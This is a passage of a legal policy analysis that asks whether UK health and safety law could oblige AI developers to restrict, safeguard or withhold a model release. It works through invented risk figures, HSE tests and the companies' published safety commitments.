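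A developer that runs its models on its own servers would find it hard to argue that its business requires unrestricted release, because Anthropic sells the same model to the general public in a restricted form and remains in business. HSE ignores whether a particular firm can afford a measure, so a smaller developer could not avoid restricting its model just by arguing that Anthropic is richer. However, one company's practice does not prove that the safeguards work well enough. The comparison also does not help with published weights, because the developer cannot block questions to a model that runs on other people's computers.

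The same evidence also weakens the case for withholding a model altogether. If safeguards remove most of the danger, withholding the model removes only what is left, at a far greater sacrifice. Events earlier in 2026 suggest that this balance can change quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic first considered a Mythos-class model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, it released a version to the public. On this account, near-total withholding was a temporary precaution while the company worked on better ones.

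Anthropic has also had to withdraw models temporarily. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. A developer can evidently switch off a leading model at once and survive for almost three weeks without it. However, the government acted under a specific power over exports, not a general duty of care. Nobody could have withdrawn the models in this way if their weights had been public.

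### A release that might kill 10,000 people

Suppose a London developer wants to release a model that would earn it £1 billion a year in profit. Every year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will use the model to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people in Britain. The figures are invented, but they make it possible to apply each test.

On average, the release causes ten deaths a year. At £2 million per death, preventing them is worth £20 million a year. Locke's highest factor is ten, so the developer would have to accept a sacrifice of up to £200 million. Withholding the model would mean giving up £1 billion, which is fifty times the benefit, so the developer could release it even on the broad reading, under which closure and non-release count as measures.

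| Test | The release | The limit | Does it favour withholding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk against sacrifice | Costs 50 times the benefit to withhold | A factor of 10 | No |
| Average risk to each person | About 1 in 7 million a year | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | No |
| HSE's figure for large accidents | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths | Yes |

The average individual risk is tiny because it spreads ten deaths across nearly 70 million people. Weighing risk against sacrifice counts all ten deaths, but a large enough profit can outweigh them. HSE's accident figure limits how often a disaster may happen, regardless of profit. If the model instead caused ten unconnected deaths every year, the first two results would stay the same, but the accident figure would not apply.

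The release is five times as likely to cause a disaster as HSE's limit allows, and the disaster would kill 200 times as many people as the smallest one the limit covers. Risk analysts often scale such a limit down in proportion to the number of deaths. For 10,000 deaths, the limit would be 1 in a million a year, and the risk from the release would be 1,000 times that.

If the Act applies to the developer, so does the weighing of risk against sacrifice, because that is the statutory test. Locke's factors are less certain to apply. His factor of two for the public at low individual risk would reduce the ceiling to £40 million, although society's particular dislike of large accidents would raise it again. The individual risk limits suit people who live beside a plant, and an AI model has no equivalent group of nearby residents.

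The accident figure itself is the part that applies least well to AI. HSE doubted whether it suited even a burst dam, and no regulator has adopted it for AI. The reason behind it is more relevant, because the sudden death of 10,000 people would shock the country whether a refinery or an AI model caused it.

### The sacrifice when the developer has another product

The developer loses the full £1 billion only if it has nothing else to sell. Suppose most customers would stay with its previous model, so the developer would keep £850 million of the profit. Withholding the new model would then cost £150 million, which is 7.5 times the benefit and within a factor of ten. On the broad reading, the developer would have to withhold it. A new company with the same model but no older one to sell could release it, though the danger to the public would be the same.

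Suppose the developer could remove 90% of the risk by blocking dangerous requests and monitoring users, at a cost of £50 million a year, including lost sales. The reduction in risk would be worth £18 million a year. The cost would be about 2.8 times the benefit, so the safeguards would be compulsory at a disproportion factor of ten, or even three. The chance of a disaster would fall to 1 in 10,000 a year, with an average of one death a year. Withholding the safeguarded model would then cost £950 million and save £2 million, a ratio of 475. For the company with an older model to sell, the extra profit from release would now be £100 million. Withholding would still cost that company fifty times the benefit, so neither company would have to withhold its model.

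The safeguarded model would also be within HSE's accident figure but still a hundred times over the scaled limit. Concluding that the Act requires safeguards and then permits release therefore does not remove the worry that led HSE to adopt a separate limit for large accidents.

Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra might also mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. Any business the developer lost as a result would count as part of its sacrifice, but on ONR's approach its customers' wasted time would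 not.

Comparing sacrifice with risk could be hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. An organisation that gives its model away may earn very little from it, perhaps £15 million a year from consulting. If publication carried the same 1 in 1,000 risk, keeping the weights private would cost less than the £20 million it saved, so the organisation would have to do it even under the plain proportionality test that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed. Researchers and small businesses might gain far more than £15 million from the free model, but regulators do not count their loss as part of the developer's sacrifice. This is a more troubling form of the bias against activities that earn their owners little.

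### When nobody knows the probability

The argument so far has relied heavily on a probability of 1 in 1,000. Nobody can measure such a probability the way an engineer measures how often a valve fails, because there is no record of similar disasters to count, and the models and safeguards change every few months. The next table varies only the probability, keeping the £1 billion profit and the 10,000 deaths, with no safeguards.

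| Yearly chance of the disaster | Average deaths a year | Greatest sacrifice required at a factor of 10 | Must the developer give up £1 billion? | Above HSE's accident figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | £2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | £200 million | No | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | £2 million | No | No |

Well-informed people could easily disagree by this much. If the developer thinks that 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely to be right, the average is just over 1 in 200. It would then have to give up slightly more than £1 billion, which is just enough to require it to withhold the model. This result depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, and changing the lower one to 1 in a million would make hardly any difference.

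The figure of 10,000 deaths is also uncertain and may be too low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could help people create biological or chemical weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. If a disaster of that size had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it would kill an average of 200 people a year, and the developer would have to sacrifice up to £4 billion to prevent it.

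HSE's procedure for highly uncertain risks would be stricter still, because the assessor assumes the event will happen and concentrates on its consequences. Ten thousand deaths valued at £2 million each come to £20 billion, a loss that no ordinary profit could justify. But HSE meant this procedure to help it choose controls for new hazards. Using it to decide whether every new technology may be sold would rule out many that turn out to be harmless.

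In a prosecution, uncertainty about the probability of a disaster would help the developer at first and then the prosecution. A jury might think an unprecedented disaster too speculative to be a material risk. If the jury did find a material risk, a developer with no credible estimate of its probability could not show that the sacrifice of withholding the model was grossly disproportionate to the risk, just as the National Coal Board could not in *Edwards*.

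### Promises and codes that mention non-release

Several instruments written for AI explicitly mention non-release, unlike the 1974 Act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This resembled HSE's unacceptable region because it applied regardless of profit. But the promise was voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

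The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they may have to take steps such as keeping the model off the market, restricting access to it, or withdrawing or recalling it. Signing is voluntary, but developers use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. None of this binds developers with respect to their British users.

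Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI withholds a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The company had evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and there had been a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that the stronger security measures had caused great cost and delay.

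OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, which meant that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The most dangerous rating the company had ever given a model led to a delay and more safeguards, which is roughly what the ordinary weighing of risk against sacrifice would also tend to produce.

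Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required measures in place before reaching the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

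Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. If a single competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. HSE would probably call such a precaution good practice and expect it sooner.

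Anthropic has also committed to explaining in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It wants the benefits to outweigh the disadvantages "from the perspective of the world at large". This standard is much closer to the justification test in radiation law than to the 1974 Act, because it counts what society gains from a model as well as what the company earns. The company makes this judgment itself, although outside experts must review some of the reports.

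Anthropic's reason for changing the policy is that a pause by one careful developer might let less careful ones set the pace of development and make the world less safe. That argument would be hard to make under section 3, which concerns the risks from an employer's own undertaking. A quarry owner cannot excuse flying rocks by saying that another quarry would have thrown them. The developer could instead argue that withholding its model would remove little risk because dangerous users would switch to a rival's. If three-quarters of the risk remained, the benefit in the example would fall from £20 million to £5 million. HSE does subtract risk that a precaution moves elsewhere, but its examples involve only the employer's own precautions, so a court might well refuse to subtract the risk from a rival's model.

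None of these promises creates a duty under the 1974 Act, but a prosecutor could use them as evidence. A developer that had publicly promised to withhold a dangerous model would struggle to argue in court that nobody in the industry considered withholding practicable. Because Anthropic has weakened its policy, this evidence is now less useful to a prosecutor than it would have been in 2025.

### The best case on each side

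The case for a duty to withhold is strongest against an established developer that employs people in Britain and has other models to sell. Even on the narrow reading, withholding one model is a way of conducting the undertaking, because the company can continue its business without it. The people at risk did not choose the danger and cannot protect themselves by being careful. The developer knows far more about the model than anyone else, and section 40 already puts the burden of proof on the party with that knowledge. If no safeguard works, or if the developer wants to publish weights that nobody can recall, withholding may be the only effective precaution left. It would be odd if the Act could require an £8 window restrictor but could not require withholding in those circumstances.

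The case against requiring a developer to withhold a model begins with *Howletts*, in which the court held that the Act does not control what work people may do. Parliament gave inspectors no means of judging whether society needs a product, and weighing risk against sacrifice would leave out most of what an AI model is worth to its users, such as a quicker diagnosis or a cheaper medicine. The result for the same model would also depend on what else the developer sold. After the event, and with criminal penalties at stake, a magistrate or jury would have to choose between estimates of a disaster that differed a thousandfold. Governments that want the power to stop a release can adopt it openly, as the European Union has done, and can then hear from the people who would lose the product.

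The case against a duty to withhold a model seems stronger for an ordinary release through the developer's own servers, because available safeguards remove much of the risk that could justify withholding it. The case for a duty is better where the developer wants to publish the weights, has good evidence of a grave danger and would lose little by keeping them private. Even then, a prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that section 3 covers harm that strangers do with a model they downloaded.

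The question could reach a tribunal before anyone was hurt. An inspector can serve a prohibition notice before an activity starts, and the developer could appeal, as Aspinall did over his tigers. But the inspector would have to know about the model in time, and no health and safety rule requires a developer to tell HSE or the local council before releasing one.
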